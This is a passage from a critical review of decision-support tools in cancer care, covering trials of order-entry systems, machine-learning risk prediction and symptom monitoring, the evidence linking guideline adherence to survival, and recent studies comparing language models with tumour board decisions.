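The comparison of intermediate-risk patients helps to distinguish a weak system from one that had little room to improve care. In *A Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Trial of a Standing Order Entry Intervention* (2022), the investigators randomly divided the 24 clinics with the new system into two groups of 12. For intermediate-risk regimens, the system added the drug automatically in one group and displayed an alert against it in the other. In the first group, 37.1 percent of patients received the drug, compared with 9.9 percent in the second.

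The same software therefore changed prescribing considerably when doctors had no settled habit and the guidelines left room for judgement. This comparison had no usual-care group, so it does not show whether the automatic order raised use or the alert lowered it. But the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that doctors ignore such systems.

The automatic orders did not change how often patients developed febrile neutropenia, which occurred in 3.7 percent of patients in both groups. The trial could have missed a small benefit. If the drug prevents two of every three episodes, giving it to 27 more patients in every 100 would lower the rate by only about 0.7 percentage points, too little for a trial of 846 patients to detect. Clinics would have to treat nearly 40 more patients to prevent one episode. The investigators concluded that neither the automatic orders nor the drug was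 worth using for everyone on these regimens.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded from the main comparison that such systems are ineffective for this purpose and recommended against them in community clinics. In a statement from SWOG, the cancer research network that ran the trial, Ramsey went further, saying that order entry systems should be used "selectively if at all in oncology". The first conclusion fits clinics that already prescribe well, but the broader one does not follow, because the system strongly affected decisions where practice was unsettled. A hospital could cheaply avoid buying a system it doesn't need by measuring its own prescribing first.

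### Extra visits for patients at high risk

In *System for High-Intensity Evaluation During Radiation Therapy (SHIELD-RT)*, Hong, Eclov and colleagues (2020) describe a trial at Duke University's cancer centre of using a machine-learning model to identify patients who needed more attention. The model estimated from a patient's records how likely they were to need emergency care or a hospital admission during radiotherapy. Each Friday, the investigators ran it for everyone who had begun treatment that week. In the first half of 2019 they assessed 963 courses of radiotherapy, of which 361 had an estimated risk of 10 percent or more.

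The investigators randomised 311 of these high-risk courses. One group of patients saw a clinician once a week, as usual, and the other had a compulsory second visit each week. The second visit required no extra tests and took a median of five minutes. Patients needed acute care in 22.3 percent of courses with weekly visits and 12.3 percent with twice-weekly visits, a difference of 10 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 18.3).

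In the twice-weekly group, patients attended 444 extra visits over 154 courses. If the 10-point difference is accurate, these visits prevented acute care in about 15 courses, or one for every 29 visits. At five minutes each, 29 visits take about two and a half hours of a clinician's time.

Because the model had classed everyone in both groups as high risk, the trial tested the effect of the extra visit and does not show that the model chose patients better than their doctors or a simple rule would have. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler model might have worked as well. But the prediction did make the extra visits more efficient. Acute care followed only 2.7 percent of low-risk courses. Even if a second weekly visit reduced that rate by the same proportion as in the high-risk group, a hospital would have to add visits to more than 80 low-risk courses to spare one patient acute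 care, compared with ten high-risk courses.

The result comes from one hospital and from a small number of courses with acute care, 35 in one group and 19 in the other. Patients and staff knew who was receiving extra visits. The investigators increased the planned number of courses from 202 to 314 partway through, though they say they did not look at the results first. They registered the study in February 2020, after it had finished, so readers cannot use the registration to confirm the original plan.

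Natesan, Eisenstein and colleagues later estimated, in *Health Care Cost Reductions with Machine Learning-Directed Evaluations during Radiation Therapy*, that medical costs averaged $3,110 per course with weekly visits and $1,494 with the extra ones. The visits themselves cost about $155 per course. Hong, Eclov and colleagues (2022) report in *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic* that, to run the model, a physicist in training spent about five hours a week extracting and checking data, and the lead investigator spent another hour and a half. Some of this work was needed because the scheduling system's labels did not reliably identify new courses of treatment. Staff and patients also missed about a fifth of the compulsory visits, often because an alert went unnoticed or a patient forgot.

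Researchers have since checked the model's predictions on more than 22,000 past treatment courses at two other centres. Jackie Wu of Duke reports in *Machine Learning Holds Promise for Predicting Acute Care Risk* that the area under the curve was 0.756 at one and 0.770 at the other, compared with 0.820 in the trial. Given one patient who needed acute care and one who did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who needed it about 76 or 77 percent of the time. The model therefore works reasonably well at other hospitals, but nobody gave those patients extra visits, so the benefit seen in the trial has not yet been replicated.

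### Prompts to talk about dying

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used a similar prediction to prompt doctors to talk with patients about their goals and the care they want near the end of life. Doctors are supposed to have this conversation with seriously ill patients, but most patients with cancer die without any record of one. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested electronic prompts that told clinicians which of their patients an algorithm had identified as likely to die within 180 days.

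The study used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group of clinicians eventually receives the prompts, starting at a randomly assigned time. Because some groups have started and others have not in any given week, researchers can separate the effect of the prompts from a general trend. The ASCO Post's *Behavioral Nudges Combined With Machine Learning Mortality Estimates May Improve Rate* reports that the rate of conversations tripled in this study of nearly 15,000 patients.

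Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported a longer follow-up of 20,506 patients in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*. Conversations with high-risk patients rose from a little over 3 percent of visits to about 13 percent. Most visits still did not include one, although a patient does not need the same conversation each time.

The prompts also reduced the use of chemotherapy and similar drugs near the end of life. The University of Pennsylvania links such treatment to side effects and unnecessary hospital stays. Other measures of end-of-life care did not change. This reduction is closer to a benefit for patients than a completed form is, but it is still a process outcome. Whether it was an improvement depends on what each patient wanted, which the records of the conversations might show.

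The effect also varied widely between doctors. In Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*, Ravi Parikh, one of the investigators, attributed the increase mainly to a small number of physicians who "really bought into the intervention". Others doubted the algorithm because it flagged patients they did not consider high risk. The result comes from one health system, and a hospital without such enthusiasts might see a much smaller increase.

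### Symptom reports from patients

In the trials of electronic symptom monitoring, patients regularly answered questions about symptoms such as pain, nausea and breathlessness, and the software alerted a nurse when a symptom was severe or getting worse.

Ethan Basch and colleagues tested such a system with 766 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering who were receiving chemotherapy for metastatic cancer. In 2017 they reported median survival of 31.2 months with monitoring and 26.0 months with usual care. The death rate was 17 percent lower with monitoring, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1 to 30 percent lower. Very few other randomised trials of any form of decision support in oncology have found longer survival. However, the investigators had designed this trial around quality of life, not survival.

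Basch's group then ran PRO-TECT, a cluster randomised trial with 1,191 patients at 52 community practices in the United States. In early results, published in 2022, patients with monitoring had better physical function, symptom control and quality of life. In the final results, published in 2025, survival was almost identical in the two groups, but patients with monitoring went longer before their first emergency visit.

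The larger trial took place in ordinary practices, which are more typical of where patients receive care than a leading cancer centre. It suggests that the five-month survival gain was an overestimate, but it does not undermine the other benefits. Patients knew whether they were being monitored, which could have influenced how they rated their quality of life, but feeling better is a clinical outcome in its own right. Before-after studies had suggested the same benefit to symptoms, and the randomised evidence supports it.

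### A trial without a result

ONCO-CODES was meant to test a much broader system at an Italian cancer hospital. Moja, Passardi and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing an evidence-based computerized decision support system linked to electronic health records*, planned to display reminders in the records of half of about 4,800 patients. The system had 262 reminders from an international collection and 39 written by the hospital. One was to consider a lower dose of a drug such as cisplatin when a patient's kidneys were failing. The software would also generate reminders for the other patients without displaying them, so that the investigators could count how often doctors dealt with the same problems unprompted.

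The main outcome was the share of reminders that doctors resolved, which the investigators expected to be 5 percent with the system and 2 percent without it. Even if a difference of that size were statistically significant, doctors using the system would still leave 95 of every 100 displayed reminders unresolved.

Some of the local reminders protected the hospital's income. Under Italian agreements with drug companies, the hospital could recover the cost of bevacizumab for lung cancer if the drug failed, but only if doctors scanned the patient between the third and fourth doses. A reminder about the scan could save money and might also help doctors stop an ineffective treatment sooner. The overall resolution rate is hard to interpret because it combines reminders like this with warnings about dangerous doses.

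The investigators assigned individual patients instead of clinics or doctors, and the protocol's estimates allowed for the contamination this can cause.

No results appear to have been published in the ten years since the protocol. The trial may have run into technical or financial problems, or its findings may have been disappointing. Readers can tell that results are missing because the investigators registered the trial and published their plan.

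### What the successful trials had in common

In the trials that changed care, the desired action was uncommon beforehand. Few high-risk patients at Pennsylvania had discussed their wishes, and patients at Duke normally saw a clinician only once a week during radiotherapy. Symptom monitoring alerted nurses to problems they might otherwise not have learned about until the next appointment. TrACER's automatic orders, by contrast, mostly prompted doctors to prescribe a drug they were already prescribing.

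The successful systems also led to a specific task. A radiotherapy patient had a second appointment, a nurse received an alert about a named symptom, or a doctor received a prompt to talk to a particular patient. General advice leaves the clinician to decide what to do next and find time for it. In SHIELD-RT the extra visit was compulsory, which largely avoided the problem of low use. These tasks add work, so the measured benefit came from the software and the staff together. A hospital that buys a prediction model without providing the appointments cannot assume it will get the same result.

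This pattern comes from a handful of trials that differ in many other ways, and common features are easy to find once the results are known. Future trials could test it directly, for example by giving every clinic the same predictions but assigning only some of them staff to act on the warnings. In TrACER's intermediate-risk comparison, the system changed what doctors did without a detectable benefit to patients.

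The trials with the best results for patients tested decision support that helped clinicians notice and manage problems during a cancer treatment they had already chosen. Trials of software for choosing a treatment, such as the cluster trial of OncoDoc2, measured whether decisions followed a guideline, not how long patients lived.

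## 2025: whether following guidelines lengthens survival

Researchers testing software for choosing a treatment can learn within months how many decisions follow the guideline, but learning how long patients live takes years and many more patients. A 2023 review by Ricci-Cabello and colleagues covered 35 studies of ways to improve adherence to breast cancer guidelines, of which 30 measured adherence and none measured patients' health. The argument that such software helps patients therefore depends on separate evidence that following guidelines lengthens life.

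### When adherence can stand in for survival

Adherence to a guideline is a good surrogate for survival only if following the guideline lengthens life, rather than just being more common among patients who would have lived longer anyway. The patient also has to receive the treatment that the board records.

The patients whose treatment the software changes must also benefit. An average benefit across all patients cannot show whether a program led a board to add hormone therapy it had forgotten or to recommend chemotherapy for the hypothetical 66-year-old with a weak heart.

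### What the meta-analysis found

*Clinical Practice Guidelines Adherence and the Impact on Health Outcomes in Oncology* (Ismaila, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 studies that related guideline adherence to the outcomes of cancer patients. Sixty-six were retrospective cohort studies, which use the records of past patients. The one randomised trial assigned patients to treatments for pancreatic cancer, not to care that did or did not follow guidelines.

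The reviewers pooled survival results from 33 studies. The hazard ratio for death was 0.64, meaning that at any given time, patients whose care followed guidelines were dying at 64 percent of the rate of other patients. The 95 percent confidence interval, 0.59 to 0.70, accounts for chance but not for bias. Ismaila and colleagues translate the result into 95 deaths per 1,000 patients with guideline-adherent care and 144 per 1,000 without it. Follow-up ranged from 1.3 to 15 years, so these figures do not describe the risk over any particular period.

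I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 97 percent. Very large studies raise this figure because their results are so precise that even modest differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But some of the differences here were large. Two studies from the same American database gave hazard ratios of 0.53 for early pancreatic cancer and 0.74 for biliary tract cancers.

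The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, was 0.24 to 1.04, so adherence may make no difference in some settings. Even this range may be too favourable, because it is symmetrical around 0.64. Statisticians normally calculate intervals for ratios on a logarithmic scale, which would probably move both ends upwards.

Ismaila and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low, meaning that the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate. They rated none of the 74 observational studies at high risk of bias, but they used a points system called the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale. They would probably have rated the studies more harshly with another tool, ROBINS-I.

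Gynaecological cancers were the only cancer type whose confidence interval included no difference, with a hazard ratio of 0.76 and an interval of 0.53 to 1.08. The interval also includes 0.64, so adherence may matter as much in these cancers as in others. Some studies of other cancers also found no benefit. The hazard ratio was 1.00 in 2,020 patients with lung cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes. Among 159 patients aged 80 or over with head and neck cancer, two-year survival was 62 percent with adherent care and 66 percent without it. Neither study is in the pooled result, but most of the other studies left out of it favoured adherence.

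In breast cancer, five studies with similar patients and follow-up gave a hazard ratio of 0.70 (0.64 to 0.77), and their results varied no more than expected by chance. *Adherence to breast cancer guidelines is associated with better survival outcomes* (Ricci-Cabello, Vásquez-Mejía and colleagues, 2020) had reported 0.67 (0.59 to 0.76). The agreement is weak confirmation, because the five studies include all four from the 2020 analysis. In the main 2025 analysis, seven of the 14 breast cancer studies drew on one German database, so some women were probably counted more than once, which would make the confidence interval too narrow.

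The 2020 review rated the certainty as moderate, but it assessed only whether adherence predicts survival, which does not show that adherence lengthens it. Its estimate of 138 more survivors per 1,000 women assumes that 43 percent of women with non-adherent care die within five years. Miller, Kreis and colleagues (2022), in *The association between guideline adherence, age and overall survival among women*, reviewed 16 breast cancer studies. In the five that reported this figure, it was between 17 and 24 percent. If 20 percent die, a hazard ratio of 0.67 implies about 61 more survivors per 1,000.

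### Frailty as a rival explanation

Frailty can make adherence to guidelines look beneficial, just as it can for agreement with Watson, because frail patients more often receive non-standard care and die sooner anyway. Even if guideline treatment had no effect on survival, adherence would look beneficial if doctors followed the guideline for 80 percent of fit patients and 40 percent of frail ones.

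| | Care followed the guideline | Care departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 fit patients, of whom 15% die | 640 patients, 96 deaths | 160 patients, 24 deaths |
| 200 frail patients, of whom 50% die | 80 patients, 40 deaths | 120 patients, 60 deaths |
| All 1,000 patients | 720 patients, 136 deaths (19%) | 280 patients, 84 deaths (30%) |

The totals correspond to a hazard ratio of about 0.6, close to the pooled result, even though the treatment helped nobody.

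Researchers can avoid this error by comparing patients of similar fitness, but only if the records show who was frail. Ismaila and colleagues used adjusted results where they could, and the original studies commonly adjusted for age, cancer stage, other illnesses and socioeconomic status. However, studies often adjusted for only some of these factors. In Miller's review, only seven of the 16 studies adjusted for other illnesses and three for socioeconomic status. Five of the seven used the Charlson index, a score based on a list of diagnoses, which can show that the invented patient has heart failure but not whether she can climb a flight of stairs.

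A Danish study of women aged 70 or over with early breast cancer shows how large the distortion may be. In *Adherence to treatment guidelines and survival in older women*, Vogsen, Bille and colleagues (2020) found that women under 80 who did not have the recommended surgery died at 8.4 times the rate of those who did, compared with 2.6 times from the age of 80. About 95 percent of the women under 80 had surgery, so the few who went without it were probably unusually ill. Most women aged 85 or over did not have surgery, and going without it was a much weaker sign of poor health at that age. Vogsen and colleagues instead took the difference between the ratios as a sign that surgery matters most for women under 80.

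In one of the more careful analyses, *Adherence to guidelines and breast cancer patients survival*, Andreano, Rebora and colleagues (2017) studied 6,333 women in the province of Milan. They gave extra weight to women whose care was unusual for someone with their characteristics, which made the adherent and non-adherent groups alike in recorded features such as age, tumour stage and education. The hazard ratio for death with adherent care, compared with non-adherent care, was 0.66. However, the method cannot balance unrecorded differences, and the timing of the deaths raises doubts. When the researchers left out women over 69, the hazard ratio was 0.55 one year after diagnosis and 1.04 after five years. Much of the treatment given after breast surgery prevents relapses that would kill years later, so a benefit that is largest in the first year seems partly to reflect a difference in initial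 health. But aggressive tumours can also kill early, and the five-year figure is imprecise (0.70 to 1.56).

Early deaths can distort the comparison in another way. Some studies in Miller's review counted care as adherent only if the patient received radiotherapy within a year of diagnosis. If a woman died before her radiotherapy, her care could count as non-adherent even if her doctors had planned it correctly.

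Comparing whole regions avoids bias from frailty, because every region has frail patients. In *Management of elderly patients with breast cancer* (2014), van de Water used this method to study 31,520 Dutch women. In the usual comparison of individual patients, women under 65 had a 75 percent higher death rate if their care did not follow guidelines. Across eight regions, adherence in this age group ranged from 55 to 66 percent, but survival did not differ significantly.

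This result is weak evidence against guidelines. Even if the whole 75 percent difference were causal, the death rate would be only about 6 percent higher in the region with the lowest adherence than in the region with the highest. The confidence interval for that comparison ran from 31 percent lower to 26 percent higher, which includes a difference of that size. Van de Water acknowledged that the regions may have been too similar to produce a difference in survival.

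Studies comparing patients treated before and after a guideline was introduced also include frail patients in both groups. *Compliance with clinical practice guidelines for breast cancer treatment* (2013) reports a hazard ratio of 0.94 (interval 0.56 to 1.56) after the Italian region of Piedmont introduced a guideline. In a Japanese study of 65,241 women with endometrial cancer, the ratio was 0.89 (0.76 to 1.04). Introducing a guideline changes only some patients' treatment, so if adherence helps, the average effect should be small. Frailty probably explains part of the pooled result of 0.64, but none of these studies can establish how much.

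### How large a survival trial would have to be

Suppose that five-year mortality is 20 percent with adherent care and 30 percent without it, and that the whole difference is causal. Adherence at Tenon hospital rose from 79.2 to 93.4 percent with OncoDoc2. Expected mortality before the change is

0.792 × 20 + 0.208 × 30 = 22.1 percent

and afterwards it is

0.934 × 20 + 0.066 × 30 = 20.7 percent

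The software would then prevent about 14 deaths per 1,000 patients, a worthwhile benefit. But a trial would need roughly 13,000 patients in each group and five years of follow-up to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

No study of guideline software has come near the 26,000 patients needed to detect such a fall. The Tenon study had 316 cases. The cluster trial of OncoDoc2 enrolled 816 patients, which would give it about an 8 percent chance of detecting the fall, even ignoring the similarity between patients at the same hospital. The nine studies in Klarenbeek's review, which found no significant change in clinical outcomes, together had less than a third of the patients needed.

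The estimate of 13,000 is also optimistic. If investigators assigned whole hospitals with 100 patients each, and the intracluster correlation for death was 0.01, they would need about 26,000 patients, or 260 hospitals, in each group. If frailty accounted for half of the 10-point difference in mortality, the benefit would shrink to 0.7 points, as in the earlier example, and detecting it would take about 50,000 patients in each group.

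### Why 100 percent is the wrong target

Some departures from a guideline are mistakes. *Nonadherence to Multimodality Cancer Treatment Guidelines in the United States* lists unfamiliarity with the guideline and failure to keep up with its revisions among the causes. Others are good medicine. *Guideline adherence of tumor board recommendations in lung cancer* describes the first recommendations that a board made for 314 patients, of which 237 followed the guideline. These were the reasons for the other 77:

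| Reason for the departure | Patients |
|---|---|
| Clinical trial, or a treatment not yet in the guideline | 31 |
| Other illness, poor general condition or intolerance of treatment | 24 |
| Justified individual decision | 14 |
| Patient's request | 4 |
| Other | 4 |

The label "justified" is open to question because no independent panel checked it. But a program that raised this board's adherence to guidelines to 100 percent would have had to keep patients out of clinical trials and override the wishes of four people.

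Following the guideline can also harm older patients. Ismaila and colleagues cite a study of people in their eighties with rectal cancer, in which 66 percent of those who received guideline treatment had complications, compared with 34 percent of the others.

The Milan data suggest the benefit may level off well below full adherence. Andreano and colleagues scored each woman's care on a set of indicators. Women whose care met 67 percent or fewer of the indicators died at 2.8 times the rate of women whose care met more than 86 percent. Women whose care met between 75 and 86 percent died at the same rate as the top group. The additional departures from guidelines in their care may have been harmless or well judged. Frailty could explain some of the high death rate in the lowest group, since a woman who misses a third of her recommended care may be too ill to have it.

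In *The adherence paradox*, Jacke, Albert and Kalder (2015) argued that departures from guidelines had contributed to better survival. They compared breast cancer patients at three German hospitals in 1996–97 and 2003–04. The share of patients whose care fully followed the guideline rose from 13 to 35 percent, but survival improved significantly only among those whose care departed from it. This does not show that the departures helped, because a single departure was enough to put a patient in the non-adherent group. Most of her treatment may have followed the guideline and improved along with it. In the later period, five-year survival was 88 percent with adherent care and 86 percent without, and the study was too small to exclude a large difference in either direction. More convincing than the paradox is their practical advice that doctors consult the guideline for every decision and depart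 from it when the patient's condition or preferences call for it.

Guidelines also change over time. *Nonadherence to changing guidelines in early breast cancer over two decades* covers 803 Finnish women diagnosed between 1992 and 2011. The share of women for whom guidelines recommended drug treatment after surgery rose from 44 to 99 percent, while adherence fell from 82 to 70 percent. More women may have received useful drugs even though adherence fell.

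### Is adherence enough?

The best argument for accepting adherence as a measure of benefit rests on the trials behind the guidelines rather than on the meta-analysis. Many breast cancer recommendations come from randomised trials that showed a survival benefit. If software leads doctors to give such a treatment to patients like those in the trials, a second trial of survival would be largely redundant. It would also need tens of thousands of patients, and lives might be lost while hospitals waited for the results.

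That argument covers only part of what an adherence score measures, because guidelines also contain recommendations based on expert opinion, and trials have enrolled few older patients. *Adherence to Treatment Guidelines and Associated Survival in Older Patients*, a study of older men with prostate cancer, found worse survival when doctors departed from the guidelines, but also describes the evidence behind some of those guidelines as weak. When the evidence is weak, the link with survival could easily be due to the patients' health, and a rise in adherence is not enough to show that software helps.

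An overall adherence score can conceal harm. Suppose that out of 100 decisions, 80 follow the guideline, 12 depart from it for good reasons and eight depart from it by mistake. If software raises adherence to 94 percent, 14 more decisions follow the guideline. At most eight of these correct mistakes, so at least six replace departures that were right for the patient.

Adherence is sufficient evidence of benefit for specific recommendations backed by strong trials, provided that the patients resemble those in the trials and actually receive the treatment. For other recommendations, evaluators should ask doctors to record why they depart from the guideline and have independent specialists judge those reasons without knowing whether the software was in use. They could then compare the number of unjustified departures before and after the software was introduced. This would need far fewer patients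 than a survival trial and would not count against a tumour board that withheld a treatment because the patient had a weak heart.

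## 2023 to 2026: language models compared with tumour boards

Researchers have mostly tested language models the way hospitals tested Watson for Oncology, by measuring concordance with tumour boards on past cases. The method still has its old weaknesses, and language models have added new ones because they produce advice quite differently from earlier systems.

### From case summary to recommendation

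A language model starts from a prompt, which typically contains instructions, a summary of the case and sometimes a list of permitted answers. For the invented 66-year-old with early breast cancer, the summary would include her biopsy and scan results and a note about her weak heart. The model uses patterns from its training text to calculate how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the recommendation is complete.

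The selection is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different advice. Suppose the model recommends hormone treatment for her 70 percent of the time and chemotherapy 30 percent. If her doctor asks four times, the chance of getting the same answer every time is 0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴, or about 25 percent. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but ordinary chat websites do not let users change it.

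Retrieval adds text from outside the model to the prompt. *Evaluation of ONCOTIMIA* (Lorenzo, Montaña-Méndez and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses retrieval to fill in tumour board forms. The program converts passages from documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and stores them in a database. When a question arrives, it finds the passages closest to the question in meaning and passes them to the model. Researchers can also put a whole guideline in the prompt, as Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues (2026) did in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*. Their guideline was more than 25 times as long as the patient description.

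With either method, a hospital can update the guideline without retraining the model, and a doctor can compare the answer with the guideline text it is based on. The model may still apply the text incorrectly.

A rule tree does offer that guarantee if the user answers its questions correctly. When OncoDoc2 gave wrong advice, its developers could retrace the path through the tree and find the question that the user had answered incorrectly. A language model has no such path, and any explanation it writes is more generated text that may not reflect how it arrived at the recommendation. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, examined the explanations for four cases in detail. The explanations were fluent and used clinical language whether or not the recommendation was correct, so a doctor has to check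 each stated fact against the patient's reports.

With a language model, doctors can enter ordinary clinical notes instead of answering about 16 fixed questions, and they can mention a weak heart even if nobody has written a rule about it. The same model can advise on many kinds of cancer, whereas OncoDoc2 covered only one.

### Thirty-one studies of older models

*Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies published between 2023 and 2025, with 3,845 patient cases in total. Twenty-nine were retrospective. The models ranged from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. All of them are now old, so the review is a better guide to research methods than to what current models can do.

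In the 11 breast cancer studies, concordance ranged from 16 to 94 percent. Older models mostly scored between 16 and 50 percent, while GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o often reached 80 to 94 percent for standard treatments. Prompts and study methods also differed, so differences between models cannot explain the whole range. A prostate cancer study found 93 percent agreement.

Results were weaker for sarcomas, rare cancers of bone and soft tissue, with 20 to 60 percent agreement in complex cases. In a test involving 21 sarcoma centres, even the recommendations from o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often differed from those of the experts. In a study of brain tumours, GPT-4 handled clear cases well but tended to recommend treatment in borderline ones, where specialists might have preferred to wait.

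Konzmann and colleagues call this pattern a "complexity gap" and caution that it comes from comparing studies with different models, prompts and scoring. Specialists also disagree with one another, as they did at Guy's Cancer Centre even over early breast cancers, so some of the apparent gap may be disagreement that would also occur between two boards.

The reviewers assessed the methods of each study, using a checklist they had designed themselves.

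| What the researchers did | Studies, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Put the same question to the model more than once | 9 |
| Concealed from assessors which advice came from the model | 8 |
| Separated minor from serious disagreements | 4 |
| Fully reported the model's settings | 3 |

Two of these faults predate language models. ONCOCIN's developers concealed the source of each treatment from their raters in the 1980s, yet 14 of the 31 studies reported that they did not use blinding. Concordance figures for Watson had also combined minor and serious disagreements. The reference standard was again usually a single board's decision, and the case summaries often left out the patient's frailty or the treatments available locally. Agreement was higher when researchers selected simple cases.

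The other two faults matter much more for language models than for rule-based software. A rule-based program gives the same answer to the same input, so asking once is enough. In a study of 362 patients with breast cancer, only 32 percent of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when researchers repeated the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fully consistent in a study of head and neck cancer, so the problem varies between models, cancers or both. Without the settings, other researchers cannot repeat the test.

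Companies also replace models faster than journals publish studies of them. Jo and colleagues tested GPT-4o in November and December 2025 and the newer GPT-5.2 in December, then published in September 2026. By the time a hospital reads such a study, the tested version may no longer be on sale. Even a version with the same name can change. On the ChatGPT website, each question went to either a faster or a slower variant of GPT-5.2, and the selection was hidden from users.

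### One hundred and seven patients, four times each

A study by Jo and colleagues shows how misleading a single query can be. It tested four models on 107 consecutive cases of liver, pancreas and bile-duct cancer from a South Korean tumour board. Each model received the same written summary of each case four times, in a new session each time, and had to choose surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, active surveillance (monitoring without immediate treatment) or further evaluation.

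| Model | First answer matched the board | Average match over four runs | Most frequent answer matched | Later answers that differed from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 64.3% | 69.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 62.9% | 68.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 72.4% | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 59.3% | 66.3% | 28.0% |

The researchers summarise agreement as roughly 60 to 70 percent, but the range was wider on the first run. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, had the highest agreement on that run, but its average over four runs was more than eight percentage points lower, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked last on both measures, although its average was much higher than its first-run score.

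Taking the most frequent of several answers reduces the effect of chance, but a doctor who asks only once may get a different answer. Ties also left between five and ten patients per model without a result here. Consistency does not prove quality, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

### Always answering "chemotherapy"

The board chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so recommending it for everyone would have matched the board in 72.0 percent of cases. Only GPT-4o exceeded that rate on the first answer, by one patient, and only Gemini 3 Pro exceeded it on average over four runs, by less than half a percentage point. Gemini 3 Pro's most frequent answer matched the board in 74.5 percent of cases, but that figure excludes five cases in which answers tied. Counting those as failures lowers it to 71.0 percent.

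The models may still have some value despite that comparison. Jo and colleagues also report an F1 score for each main treatment, with 1 being perfect. For surgery, the score combines the share of the board's surgery patients that the model identified with the share of the model's surgery recommendations that matched the board's. On its first answers, GPT-4o scored 0.520 for surgery and 0.836 for chemotherapy. These figures and the overall total are enough to reconstruct its matches with the board.

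| Board's decision | Patients | Matched by GPT-4o | Matched by always answering "chemotherapy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 77 | 61 | 77 |
| Surgery | 25 | 13 | 0 |
| Anything else | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 107 | 78 | 77 |

GPT-4o identified about half of the patients whom the board sent for surgery, and the constant answer identified none. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0 for the constant answer. GPT-4o missed 12 patients whom the board sent for surgery and recommended surgery for another 12 for whom the board had chosen something else. A surgeon would want to know about both groups, but the overall percentage does not show either.

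The 72 percent baseline depends on how the study scored a match, which was by comparing only the treatment that would start first. If the board planned chemotherapy followed by a decision about surgery, the study recorded "chemotherapy". A model that recommended immediate surgery was marked wrong, even though both plans aimed to remove the tumour, while chemotherapy recommended only to slow an incurable cancer would have counted as a match. The choice of drugs did not affect the score. If a match required the same drugs and the same aim, both the constant answer and the models would match fewer cases.

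Other studies look better against this baseline. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 cases of bile-duct cancer and 50 of liver-cell cancer from a hospital in Aachen, Germany. Farzaliyeva and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 with MedGemma, a smaller medical model that hospitals can run on their own computers, on 300 cases of colorectal cancer in Turkey. The last column of the next table shows how many more cases each model matched than the constant answer did, out of the most it could have gained.

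| Cases | Model | Matched | Constant answer matched | Gain, out of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues, 107 | GPT-4o, first answer | 78 | 77 (chemotherapy) | 1 of 30 |
| Palzer and colleagues, 50 bile-duct | GPT-5.4 | 40 | 28 (surgery) | 12 of 22 |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 | 28 | 0 of 22 |
| Palzer and colleagues, 50 liver-cell | GPT-5.4 | 33 | 10 (surgery) | 23 of 40 |
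| Same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 10 | 9 of 40 |
| Farzaliyeva and colleagues, 300 | Gemini 2.5 with guideline | 255 | 126 (chemotherapy before or after surgery) | 129 of 174 |
| Same | MedGemma, temperature 0 | 211 | 126 | 85 of 174 |

GPT-5.4 agreed with the tumour board in 80 percent of bile-duct cancer cases and 66 percent of liver-cell cancer cases. Liver-cell cancer has more treatment options, and giving the same answer in every case would have matched no more than a fifth of the board's decisions. Relative to the best constant answer for each cancer, GPT-5.4 did about equally well in both, closing slightly more than half of the gap to full agreement. These figures still cannot be used to rank models from different studies, because the treatment categories and case summaries differed.

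### What the disagreements were about

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often disagreed with the Aachen board because it recommended more tests. It recommended them in 22 of the 50 bile-duct cases, while the board did so in three. Some of these recommendations may have been reasonable, since doctors had diagnosed 19 of the 50 patients without a tissue sample. The study counted them as failures because the board had gone ahead without them.

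In four bile-duct cases the board chose surgery and GPT-5.4 did not. Surgeons removed the whole tumour from two of these patients, who were still alive when the researchers reported the results. In the other two, surgeons found during the operation that they could not remove the tumour, and both patients later died. These outcomes favour neither the board nor the model, and four cases are too few to show whose judgement was better.

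Palzer and colleagues put each case to the models only once and entered all the cases in a single chat, so earlier cases could have influenced the advice for later ones. The board made its decisions in 2022 and 2023, up to four years before the models were released. The researchers told the models to use only information available when the board met, but a model may not be able to separate older medical knowledge from newer.

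In the Turkish study, the most common serious disagreement was about patients who might not have needed treatment. The board assigned 84 patients to active surveillance, and MedGemma recommended chemotherapy before or after surgery for 49 of them. Two senior board members, who did not know which model had written each recommendation, judged 12.3 percent of MedGemma's recommendations and 2.3 percent of Gemini's to be harmful. Because their own board's decisions were the reference standard, they may have judged departures from those decisions severely. Even so, a hospital can learn more about risk from these grades than from the difference between 70 and 85 percent agreement.

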